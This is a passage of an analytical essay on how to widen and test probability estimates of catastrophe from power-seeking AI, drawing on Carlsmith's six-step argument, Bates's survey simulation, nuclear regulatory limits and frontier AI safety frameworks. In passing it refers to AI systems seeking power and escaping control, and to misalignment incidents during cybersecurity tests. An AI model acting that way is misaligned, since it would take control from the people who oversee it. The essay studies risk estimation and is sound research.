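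The five percent estimate also came with two ranges, both in a footnote. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His own central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. He did not call either one a 90 percent range. If an analyst treats them as 90 percent ranges and widens them around 5 percent with k = 2, the first becomes 0.2 to 89 percent and the second 0.2 to 19 percent. The second range shows how much one person's judgment varied from day to day, which is a poor measure of how far that judgment might be from the truth.

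### Widening the product or the steps

To compare the two procedures, suppose that every widened quantity follows a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 2. The 90 percent range then runs from about 1/27 of the central odds to 27 times them. For a step with a central estimate of 40 percent, that range is about 2 to 95 percent.

Widening the 5 percent estimate on the log-odds scale gives a range of 0.2 to 59 percent. The median stays at 5 percent, but the mean rises, as it does for other small estimates, to about 13 percent.

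For a step above 50 percent the mean moves the other way. The log-odds of 80 percent are 1.39. Adding 2 gives 96.7 percent and subtracting 2 gives 35.1 percent, so the upward move gains 17 percentage points and the downward move loses 45. Averaged over the whole curve, 80 percent becomes 70 percent. If the errors in the six steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the six means:

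| Step | Stated | Mean after widening | Running product, stated | Running product, widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 59.3% | 65% | 59.3% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 70.0% | 52% | 41.5% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 59.3% | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 43.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 86.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% |

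Widening the six steps lowers four of them and raises two, which multiplies the product by 0.8 and gives a mean of 4 percent. Applying the same standard deviation directly to the product gives a mean of 13 percent.

The median of the product changes even more, falling from 5 to about 1 percent, although each step keeps its own median. One very low step is enough to make the product tiny, and the other steps can't compensate because none can exceed 100 percent. An analyst who widens the steps therefore also changes the final estimate unintentionally.

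The result also depends on how many steps the estimator divides the argument into. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. Widening each probability independently gives means of 59.3, 40.7 and 30.0 percent, which multiply to 7.2 percent. The mean after widening is thus 13 percent with one step, 7 percent with three and 4 percent with six, although Carlsmith regarded all these versions as roughly the same estimate.

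The calculations above treat Carlsmith's stated probabilities as medians. If he meant them as means, widening each step independently around its mean leaves the mean of the product at 5.1 percent.

### When the steps are wrong together

Errors in the six steps are unlikely to be independent. Someone who underestimates how difficult it is to control an AI system's aims will probably give figures that are too low for the third, fourth and fifth steps. In the extreme case, all six estimates are wrong by the same amount in log-odds and in the same direction. Raising all six by 2 increases the product from 5 to 58 percent, while lowering them all by 2 reduces it to less than one in 10,000.

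| What the analyst widens | Median | Mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product only | 5% | 13% | 59% |
| Six steps, independent errors | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Six steps, identical errors | 5% | 21% | 85% |

If the errors of any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about 12 percent, so the low figure of 4 percent depends on assuming the errors are independent. The 12 percent is close to the result of widening the product directly, but that is a coincidence of these particular numbers.

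Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, but that would remove the problem only if he had conditioned perfectly. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two steps has a probability of 80 percent if it is hard and 20 percent if it is easy. The first step then has a probability of 50 percent. If it happens, control is probably hard, and the probability of the second step rises to 68 percent. The probability that both happen is therefore 34 percent. An estimator who forgets to update would give each step 50 percent and get 25 percent.

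Carlsmith names this as a possible bias in his own method. Another is a general reluctance to give any step a very high probability, which lowers the product with each added step. He also notes that a forecaster who skips the steps may overlook how many things have to happen. An analyst therefore can't tell from the six numbers how much correlation they already include, and adding more could count it twice.

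### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates used survey answers rather than an assumed curve to give each step a range of probabilities. Bates, whose background is in health economics, asked readers of three online forums about a modified version of Carlsmith's argument. This version had no deadline, assumed that someone had invented artificial general intelligence, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Of the 42 respondents, 14 called themselves experts to some degree.

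Their average answers to the six questions were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent. The respondents gave an average of 23.2 percent when asked directly for the overall probability. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew an answer to each question from a separately chosen random respondent and multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to argue that nobody should be surprised to see no alien civilizations, even if the expected number of them is large.

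The headline result was 1.6 percent. More than half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent. Bates writes that about 38 percent were in the lowest category, while a reader quoting the essay's figures gave 33.2 percent for worlds with a risk below 1 percent. At the high end, 7.6 percent had a risk above 35 percent, and about 5 percent had at least a 50 percent risk.

The 1.6 percent is a *geometric mean of odds*, calculated by averaging the simulated results in log-odds and converting back to a probability. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean of the same simulations was 9.65 percent. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore has two parts. The first comes from the respondents' average answers to each question, which were also geometric means of odds. Replacing them with arithmetic means lowers the product from 18.7 to 9.7 percent, because most of the steps are above one half. The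 same effect lowered Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1 to 4.1 percent, and it occurs without simulation. The rest of the fall, from 9.7 to 1.6 percent, comes from averaging the final results with the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean.

Mixing the respondents' answers also assumes that their errors are independent. One commenter imagined a person who gives 10 percent for all six steps and another who gives 99 percent for all six. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 47 percent. If a simulation draws each step from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.6 percent, and most of the simulated worlds use a combination of answers that neither person gave.

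In reply, Bates found only modest correlations in the survey and thought they would not change the conclusion. But another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers, which gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3 percent instead of about 9.6, and a geometric mean of 2.3 percent instead of 1.6. Missing answers account for a little of the difference. Bates also tried dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The headline figure is therefore not firm, because it depends heavily on a few extreme answers, though the distribution still leaned toward low-risk worlds without them.

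The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which mean should guide a decision

Several commenters objected that a decision should rest on the arithmetic mean. One of them described a game in which the player needs heads from two coins. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and the player considers the two equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, with an arithmetic mean of 25 percent. At that chance, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of only about 9 percent, at which the same bet appears to lose $11 on average, so someone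 who used it would turn down a good bet.

The difficulty also appears in Bates's own results, where 7.6 percent of worlds have a risk above 35 percent. Those worlds alone make the overall probability of catastrophe at least 2.7 percent, so nobody can accept that distribution and also hold that the probability is 1.6 percent.

Bates replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the essay was about the distribution, not any single summary of it. To explain why the distribution matters, Bates compared the world to a house with a 10 percent chance of fire each year. The owner then learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those houses have a 50 percent chance of fire while the others have 1 percent. The owner should first find out which kind of house it is, because a badly wired house needs new wiring and the others need almost nothing.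 Bates likewise wanted funders to spend more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low, and especially on whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power.

That is a good argument for keeping the distribution, but it doesn't justify using the 1.6 percent figure. Until the owner finds out who did the wiring, a fair insurance premium depends on the arithmetic mean. Geometric means are easier to justify when an analyst pools several people's forecasts of the same event, since some studies of past forecasts have found that they work well for that purpose. Bates's simulation began with people's forecasts and then treated the combinations as possible worlds, each with its own risk. On that reading, the figure for a bet or a budget is 9.65 percent, or about 17 percent if each respondent's answers are kept together.

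### Routes outside the six steps

Multiplying steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith calls estimates based on his steps lower bounds. People might, for example, build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He would have added one or two percentage points for such cases, an adjustment he describes as "especially unprincipled". The adjusted estimate still leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI they control, and those in which AI fails without seeking power.

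*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a more basic objection, that Carlsmith's framing may bias everyone who uses it toward low numbers. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. The reviewer would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took three achievements, each with a 90 percent chance given the ones before, humanity would have a 27 percent chance of falling short. Multiplying steps tends to produce small numbers, and here it would lower the estimate for safety instead of the estimate for catastrophe. Neither framing is neutral, and widening the estimate for each step can't show which is right.

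Widening also makes the omitted routes more important. If an analyst treats Carlsmith's extra two percentage points for these routes as a separate estimate and widens it with the same standard deviation of 2, its mean becomes 7.3 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the six steps after independent widening. The omitted routes get the higher estimate only because the analyst widened them as a single number and the main argument as six.

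"Carlsmith's estimate, widened with a standard deviation of 2" could have a mean of 4, 13 or 21 percent. Before anyone can use such a figure, the analyst has to state whether the widening applies to the steps or to the product, how strongly the errors in the steps are correlated, and whether the result includes routes outside the model. In the simplest version, the analyst would state that the 5 percent is a median for power-seeking AI alone by 2070, that only the product was widened, and that other routes would add to the risk.

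## A limit of one in ten thousand: when a widened range passes or fails

After settling what an estimate covers and what to widen, an analyst has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The figures from the British nuclear example can also illustrate this step for AI: a central estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, an error factor of 10 and a tolerance limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Whether the widened range passes depends on the inflation factor and the regulator's test.

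### Testing a low estimate

In an upper-bound test, the regulator checks whether the 95th percentile is within the limit. The stated estimate just passes, but widening it with k = 2 puts the 95th percentile over the limit by a factor of ten.

In a mean test, the regulator compares the average of the whole distribution with the limit. If the distribution is normal on the log-odds scale, the mean of the stated estimate is 0.27 in 10,000, which is well below the limit. With k = 2 the mean is 4.4 in 10,000, which fails. The estimate starts to fail at a k of about 1.5. The result would therefore depend on an old dispute about valves, because the estimate would pass with the 1.4 that Martz allowed in one case and fail with the 1.95 of common reactor practice.

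A regulator can also look at the exceedance probability, the chance that the true risk is above the limit. The limit is ten times the central estimate, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations above the center of the stated distribution. Widening with k = 2 doubles the standard deviation but leaves the center and the limit unchanged, so the limit is then 0.82 standard deviations above the center. On a normal curve, that makes the exceedance probability 21 percent.

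| k | Upper bound | Mean | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as stated) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.27 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 10 in 10,000 | 4.4 in 10,000 | 21% |
| 3 | 99 in 10,000 | 61 in 10,000 | 29% |
| 4 | 909 in 10,000 | 250 in 10,000 | 34% |

The exceedance probability rises much more slowly than the other two figures, and it can never pass 50 percent while the central estimate is below the limit. The regulator must set a maximum for it before it can be used to pass or fail an estimate. If the maximum is 5 percent, the test is the same as the upper-bound test. If the maximum is 25 percent, the estimate passes with k = 2 and fails with k = 3. The exceedance probability also doesn't measure how far above the limit the risk might be, so a 5 percent chance that the risk is 2 in 10,000 counts the same as a 5 percent chance that catastrophe is certain.

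If a regulator compares the central estimate with the limit, the inflation factor k doesn't affect the result, because widening leaves the median unchanged. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 therefore passes for any k. But this test ignores everything above the median, so it would also pass a technology with a 49 percent chance of being certain to cause a catastrophe.

### Testing an estimate above the limit

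An annual estimate of 1 in 1,000, again with an error factor of 10, is ten times the limit. Its lower bound equals the limit of 1 in 10,000, so there is a 5 percent chance that the true risk is within the limit. Widening raises that chance to 21 percent with k = 2, 29 percent with k = 3 and 34 percent with k = 4.

Widening the range with k = 2 raises the mean from 26 in 10,000 to about 200 in 10,000. The estimate therefore fails the mean test by a larger factor, even though the analyst's confidence that the risk exceeds the limit falls from 95 to 79 percent.

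This matters if someone has the burden of proof. A developer who must show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is within the limit fails at every k. But if the law requires a regulator to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is above the limit before banning a system, the stated range just meets that standard, and the range widened with k = 2 does not. A developer fighting a ban then has a good reason to argue that the risk estimate was overconfident, just as a critic does when the estimate is low.

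Widening also enlarges the set of estimates for which neither side can prove its case. If the odds could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the set is as follows.

| k | Central estimates that leave both sides short of 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 11 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2 |

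The range in the last row would include every group's median from the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, from the public's 1 in 30 million to the concerned group's 25 percent. Those medians cover most of a century, so the limit they are compared with would have to cover the same period. With k = 4, an upper-bound test therefore rejects nearly every estimate anyone has offered, while a test that puts the burden of proof on the regulator rejects almost none.

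### What regulators compare with their limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly uses the mean. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes that operators want to make to their nuclear plants. If a change would raise the frequency of core damage by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, NRC considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. NRC normally won't consider larger increases. The guide specifies mean values for the initial comparison with these figures.

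The limit of 1 in 10,000 is older than the guide. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, traces it through several proposals made after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In 1980 NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed limits on expected values, reasoning that an average over the possible probabilities reflects some of the uncertainty. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed its own limits for mean values and warned that a regulator who used more conservative estimates of risk should raise the limits to match.

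That warning applies to widened ranges. A limit that regulators chose for means becomes much stricter when applied to a 95th percentile. For the stated estimate of 1 in 100,000, the upper bound is almost four times the mean, so testing the upper bound instead of the mean is like cutting the limit to about a quarter of its value.

The Commission adopted mean estimates in its 1986 safety goal policy. According to an NRC staff paper (1999), the goals account for uncertainty implicitly because they refer to the mean of a distribution. The Advisory Committee doubted that this would work well, and complained a few months before the policy appeared that it could find no appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decisions.

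Means are also easier to combine. A plant's total risk comes from fires, floods, earthquakes and internal faults, and analysts can add the mean for each to get the mean for the whole plant, which they can't do with medians or 95th percentiles.

The mean in Regulatory Guide 1.174 includes uncertainty about inputs, such as failure rates, and any doubts about the model that the analysts have represented explicitly. They can do this by multiplying a model's result by an adjustment factor, which is a fair precedent for an inflation factor. The mean leaves out the remaining doubts, including hazards that nobody analyzed, and NRC concedes that these cannot be treated formally in the same way. Operators have to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would leave the result on the same side of the guideline. When the calculated risk is close to the guideline, they need a more convincing case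 and NRC reviews it more intensively. NRC also describes the lines between acceptable and unacceptable risk as deliberately blurry, so a mean of 0.9 in 10,000 does not pass automatically.

Elsewhere the choice is less clear. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for the probability that a system will fail when needed. Engineers calculate this probability, compare it with the target and reduce the risk if it is too high (Abrahamsen 2010). Strigini and Wright point out that such a requirement has at least two readings when the probability is uncertain. It may mean that the average must be below the target, or that engineers must have some minimum confidence that the true value does not exceed it. A widened estimate can meet one reading and fail the other. With k = 1.4, for example, the estimate of 1 in 100,000 has a mean of 0.7 in 10,000, which is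 below the limit, and an upper bound of 2.5 in 10,000, which is above it.

Even when a rule specifies a level of confidence, that confidence may not be about the true risk. The US rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for nuclear waste in New Mexico, requires at least 95 percent statistical confidence about the mean and median of the estimated radiation doses, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The applicant must also produce enough estimates that the highest has at least a 95 percent chance of exceeding the 99th percentile, which takes 299 independent runs of the model. More runs increase this statistical confidence but don't show whether the model is right.

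### How low the central estimate has to be

A developer who knows that a regulator will widen her estimate can work backward to the central estimate she needs. On the upper-bound test, it has to lie below the limit by a factor of about f to the power k. The figures for the mean test come from a numerical calculation with the same normal curve. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an error factor of 10, the estimates are:

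| k | Highest central estimate that passes on the upper bound | Highest central estimate that passes on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 475,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 32 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 3.6 billion |

The mean test is more lenient for small inflation factors and much stricter for large ones. With k = 4, a central estimate of 1 in 100 million has an upper bound at the limit, but the mean is 9 in 10,000. Most of that mean comes from the part of the curve beyond the 95th percentile, where the shape is purely an assumption, so a regulator should put little trust in the exact figures for k = 3 and 4.

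Nuclear engineers have considered margins this large. In 1981 Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound on the acceptable risk to a person of 1 in 10,000 a year, together with a design target of 1 in 100 million. The gap was there to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. It is the same as the gap that k = 4 requires here. (NRC's history also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which would be 1 in 10 million and would match k = 3.)

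Starr was writing about the risk to one person from a technology with a detailed engineering model. For AI, most published estimates are far above even the 1 in a million needed for k = 2. The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and calls the claimed probabilities of AI disaster "very far from tiny".

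### Whether anyone can believe such a low figure

A developer might still produce an argument that the risk from her system is 1 in 100 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a regulator shouldn't take such a number at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound, and the argument may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

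P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts a risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these two chances gives 1 in a million. The reader's probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

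With a 1 percent chance of a flaw and a 1 percent annual risk if there is one, the second term is 1 in 10,000. That equals the limit by itself, whether the developer's own figure is 1 in a million or 1 in 100 billion.

A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be 0.1 to 1 percent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results, though most were rounding and copying errors.

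Some flaws are in the model or theory rather than the arithmetic. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed for a deeper reason, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. An inflation factor based on ordinary past errors would not have covered Kelvin's error.

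The closest precedent for a safety argument about human extinction comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without visible disaster. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that at least one was wrong. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. Their corrected bound was even lower, at 1 in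 a trillion per year, but it depended on a new argument that could also be wrong.

Physicists published no probability that black holes created at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis, mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. Nobody could justify that much confidence in any argument, so the figure is almost useless for estimating the total risk.

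The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to choose. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for a collider. For AI, one reasonable choice is the risk the regulator would have assumed without the argument. An annual risk of 1 percent is high by this standard, since it implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent by 2070 averages about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, that makes the second term 1 in 100,000, which is within the limit but still ten times the 1 in a million that the developer needs for k = 2. The second term therefore depends on the same disputed estimates of AI risk, and a safety argument can reduce it only as far as people trust the argument.

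A flawed argument could also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the 10 percent chance that they are right raises the probability to about 1 in 10 million.

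They also don't hold that very small probabilities are always unbelievable. Lottery operators rely on such probabilities every day, but a lottery has a simple mechanism that its operators designed.

### Why the tests respond differently to a possible flaw

A 1 percent chance of a flaw can make an estimate fail the mean test while passing all the others. Suppose the developer's distribution is centered on 1 in 100 million, and the regulator adds a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent. The median and the 95th percentile barely move, because the added possibility occupies only the top 1 percent of the distribution. The exceedance probability rises by about one percentage point. The mean jumps to just over 1 in 10,000, which is above the limit.

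This is a strong argument for using the mean when the harm is a catastrophe that can happen only once. The most likely cause of disaster may be that the experts have misunderstood something, and a test based on the 95th percentile leaves out any such possibility if its probability is well below 5 percent. But the mean then depends almost entirely on two guesses, and a regulator who triples both makes it about nine times larger. The NRC avoids these guesses by leaving unmodeled doubts out of the mean and asking for a margin instead.

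A developer can reduce the second term by adding an argument that would hold even if the main one failed. If each of two arguments has a 1 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent when both are flawed, the term falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider had this structure. It argued that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

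Reactor regulators took a similar approach. In 1980 the Advisory Committee thought it would be hard to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, because sabotage, earthquakes or several simultaneous failures were possible. It therefore wanted separate limits on core melts and on the release of radioactive material after a melt. In 1987 it recommended that the chance of a large release after a core melt be less than one in ten. This approach doesn't rely on a single very small probability, but the protections against melting and against release must not share a weakness.

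Independence is doubtful for AI. Two arguments for a system's safety may both rely on the assumption that it will behave in use as it does in tests. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared assumption like this is false and both arguments fail, the second term rises back to about 1 in 100,000.

### Break-even k as a measure of margin

Since nobody has measured k for AI estimates, an analyst can leave it open and report the value at which the verdict changes. For the upper-bound test, this *break-even k* is the distance from the central estimate to the limit divided by the distance from the central estimate to the stated upper bound, both in log-odds:

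break-even k = [L(limit) − L(central estimate)] / [L(upper bound) − L(central estimate)].

For the estimate of 1 in 100,000 with an error factor of 10, the two distances are equal, so the break-even k is 1 and the estimate has no margin. With a central estimate of 1 in a million and the same error factor, the break-even k is 2. A value below 1 means that the stated range already crosses the limit, and a negative value means that the central estimate is above it.

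People who disagree about k can still agree on the break-even value, which is how overconfident the estimator must have been for the conclusion to change. They can compare it with the overconfidence found in other fields. A break-even k of 2 would just cover the typical errors in Shlyakhter's physical measurements, but not those in his population and energy forecasts. The mean test has its own break-even value, about 1.5 for the estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the analyst has to state which test was used.

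A narrower stated range gives a better result on this measure, as it does with widening. If the estimator of 1 in 100,000 had given an error factor of 3 instead of 10, the break-even k would be 2.1 instead of 1, even with the same risk and evidence. Reporting the ratio of the limit to the central estimate as well is therefore safer, because that ratio is 10 in both cases. In Mosleh and Feldman's record, between 5 and 10 percent of expert estimates were too low by a factor of more than 10, and very small estimates probably did worse.

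A regulator can also use the ratio for estimates that have no range. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or half the limit. It passes if the regulator compares only the median, but it would fail if their estimate is too low by a factor of slightly more than two. The AI experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the limit.

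## Frontier AI safety frameworks and the dispute over numerical limits

The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes from the nuclear industry. To judge an estimate of AI risk, a regulator would need a limit chosen for AI, and might look for one in AI companies' *frontier safety frameworks*. There, the companies describe how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable systems, but they rarely say how probable a catastrophe would have to be before they judged the risk too high.

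### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

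A few companies specified how severe a harm would have to be, but not what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set a threshold for some kinds of misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind considered its thresholds for misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend) exploratory, so it attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

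The frameworks mostly contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Some of these include numbers. One of OpenAI's thresholds is AI that produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. That figure measures the speed of research, and converting it into a probability of catastrophe requires a separate risk model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds capture whether harm is possible but often leave out external factors, such as who might misuse the system. A model could therefore stay below its threshold while the risk from it rose.

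Some companies also judge their risk relative to their competitors'. At the time of the 2025 evaluation, Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already built a similarly dangerous system without those safeguards, since Anthropic would add little to the existing risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can rise unnoticed when every developer uses a moving baseline. If ten developers each add annual risk at the limit of 1 in 10,000, together they add almost 1 in 1,000.

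Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. But they may express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often omit the margin.

### What a rating of "low" leaves out

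Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, the new version relies less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall judgments of risk, which the company publishes in regular Risk Reports. Anthropic has given its headline ratings in words rather than numbers, such as "very low, but higher than for previous models" for the overall risk from Mythos Preview.

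In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The company gave the same rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The widening rule needs a central estimate and a range, so an analyst can't apply it to a risk described only as "low". The word could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 percent. With an error factor of 10 and k = 2, the upper bound is about 1 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

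It also needs a time period and a defined harm. The rating, as quoted, has no time period, and "catastrophic" has no single meaning. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate was for the death of nearly everyone.

If the August change in the rating reflected only greater uncertainty, the rating can't describe a median, because widening doesn't move the median. But the incidents may also have persuaded the company that the risk was higher than it had thought, which would be recalibration. The change in wording is consistent with either explanation.

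Verbal ratings rank risks but do not show how far apart they are. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had described the alignment risk of two new models as "low" when the main text rated it "very low". The correction showed that the summary had overstated the risk, but not whether by a factor of two or a hundred.

### Limits that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues want numerical limits on risk, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a limit alone to decide whether a company may release a system. They propose that a company or regulator choose a limit, then model how a system's abilities could lead to harm. The level of ability at which the estimated risk crosses the limit would help set the capability threshold. Everyday decisions would rest mainly on tests of ability, which are more reliable than estimates of risk.

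Supporters of numerical limits argue that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a system. For example, a company might be accepting a 0.01 percent increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. If the company states its limit before estimating the risk, it will find it harder to decide afterward that whatever estimate it reached is acceptable.

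But uncertainty in a risk estimate carries over to any capability threshold based on it. Suppose a company grades its systems in levels, each with ten times the annual risk of the one below. Under the upper-bound test with an error factor of 10, raising k by 1 lowers the highest permitted level by one. So even if testers can tell which level a system has reached, the level at which the company should stop depends on k.

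A limit that only informs decisions may also fail to restrain anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company under commercial pressure could treat an exceeded limit as one consideration among many and proceed. Koessler and colleagues partly address this by proposing compulsory steps for a company that exceeds the limit, such as running more tests or notifying a regulator with the power to veto the release.

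They also worry that a limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no assessor controls the final figure. Someone must still combine the answers, and as with Carlsmith's six steps, widening the estimate for each stage separately can lower the mean.

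Widened ranges work better with rules that make certain steps compulsory than with a strict pass-or-fail rule. If an estimate passes with k = 1 but fails with k = 2, that is a good reason to test the system further but a weak reason to ban it.

### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They do not object to forecasting for research or private decisions. But they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they see no way to justify the probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from data on similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody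 has a comparable theory of AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and their credibility depends on the forecaster's.

A good forecasting record would not help much, because it is almost no evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit affects one forecast in a hundred. It worsens her expected logarithmic score on those forecasts by something on the order of 0.01, and her average score by something on the order of 0.0001. Distinguishing such a small difference from chance variation would take roughly a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

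An inflation factor based on forecasters' records would therefore miss this fault, and widening would not correct it, because the central estimate itself is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor add that common scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their beliefs, though what people usually mean by a belief may be closer to the median. If forecasters do report means, widening the published estimates as if they were medians raises them by mistake.

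The widened ranges support much of this criticism, since with k = 4 the result depends on who has the burden of proof and hardly at all on the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, expecting that restrictions would increase the risk.

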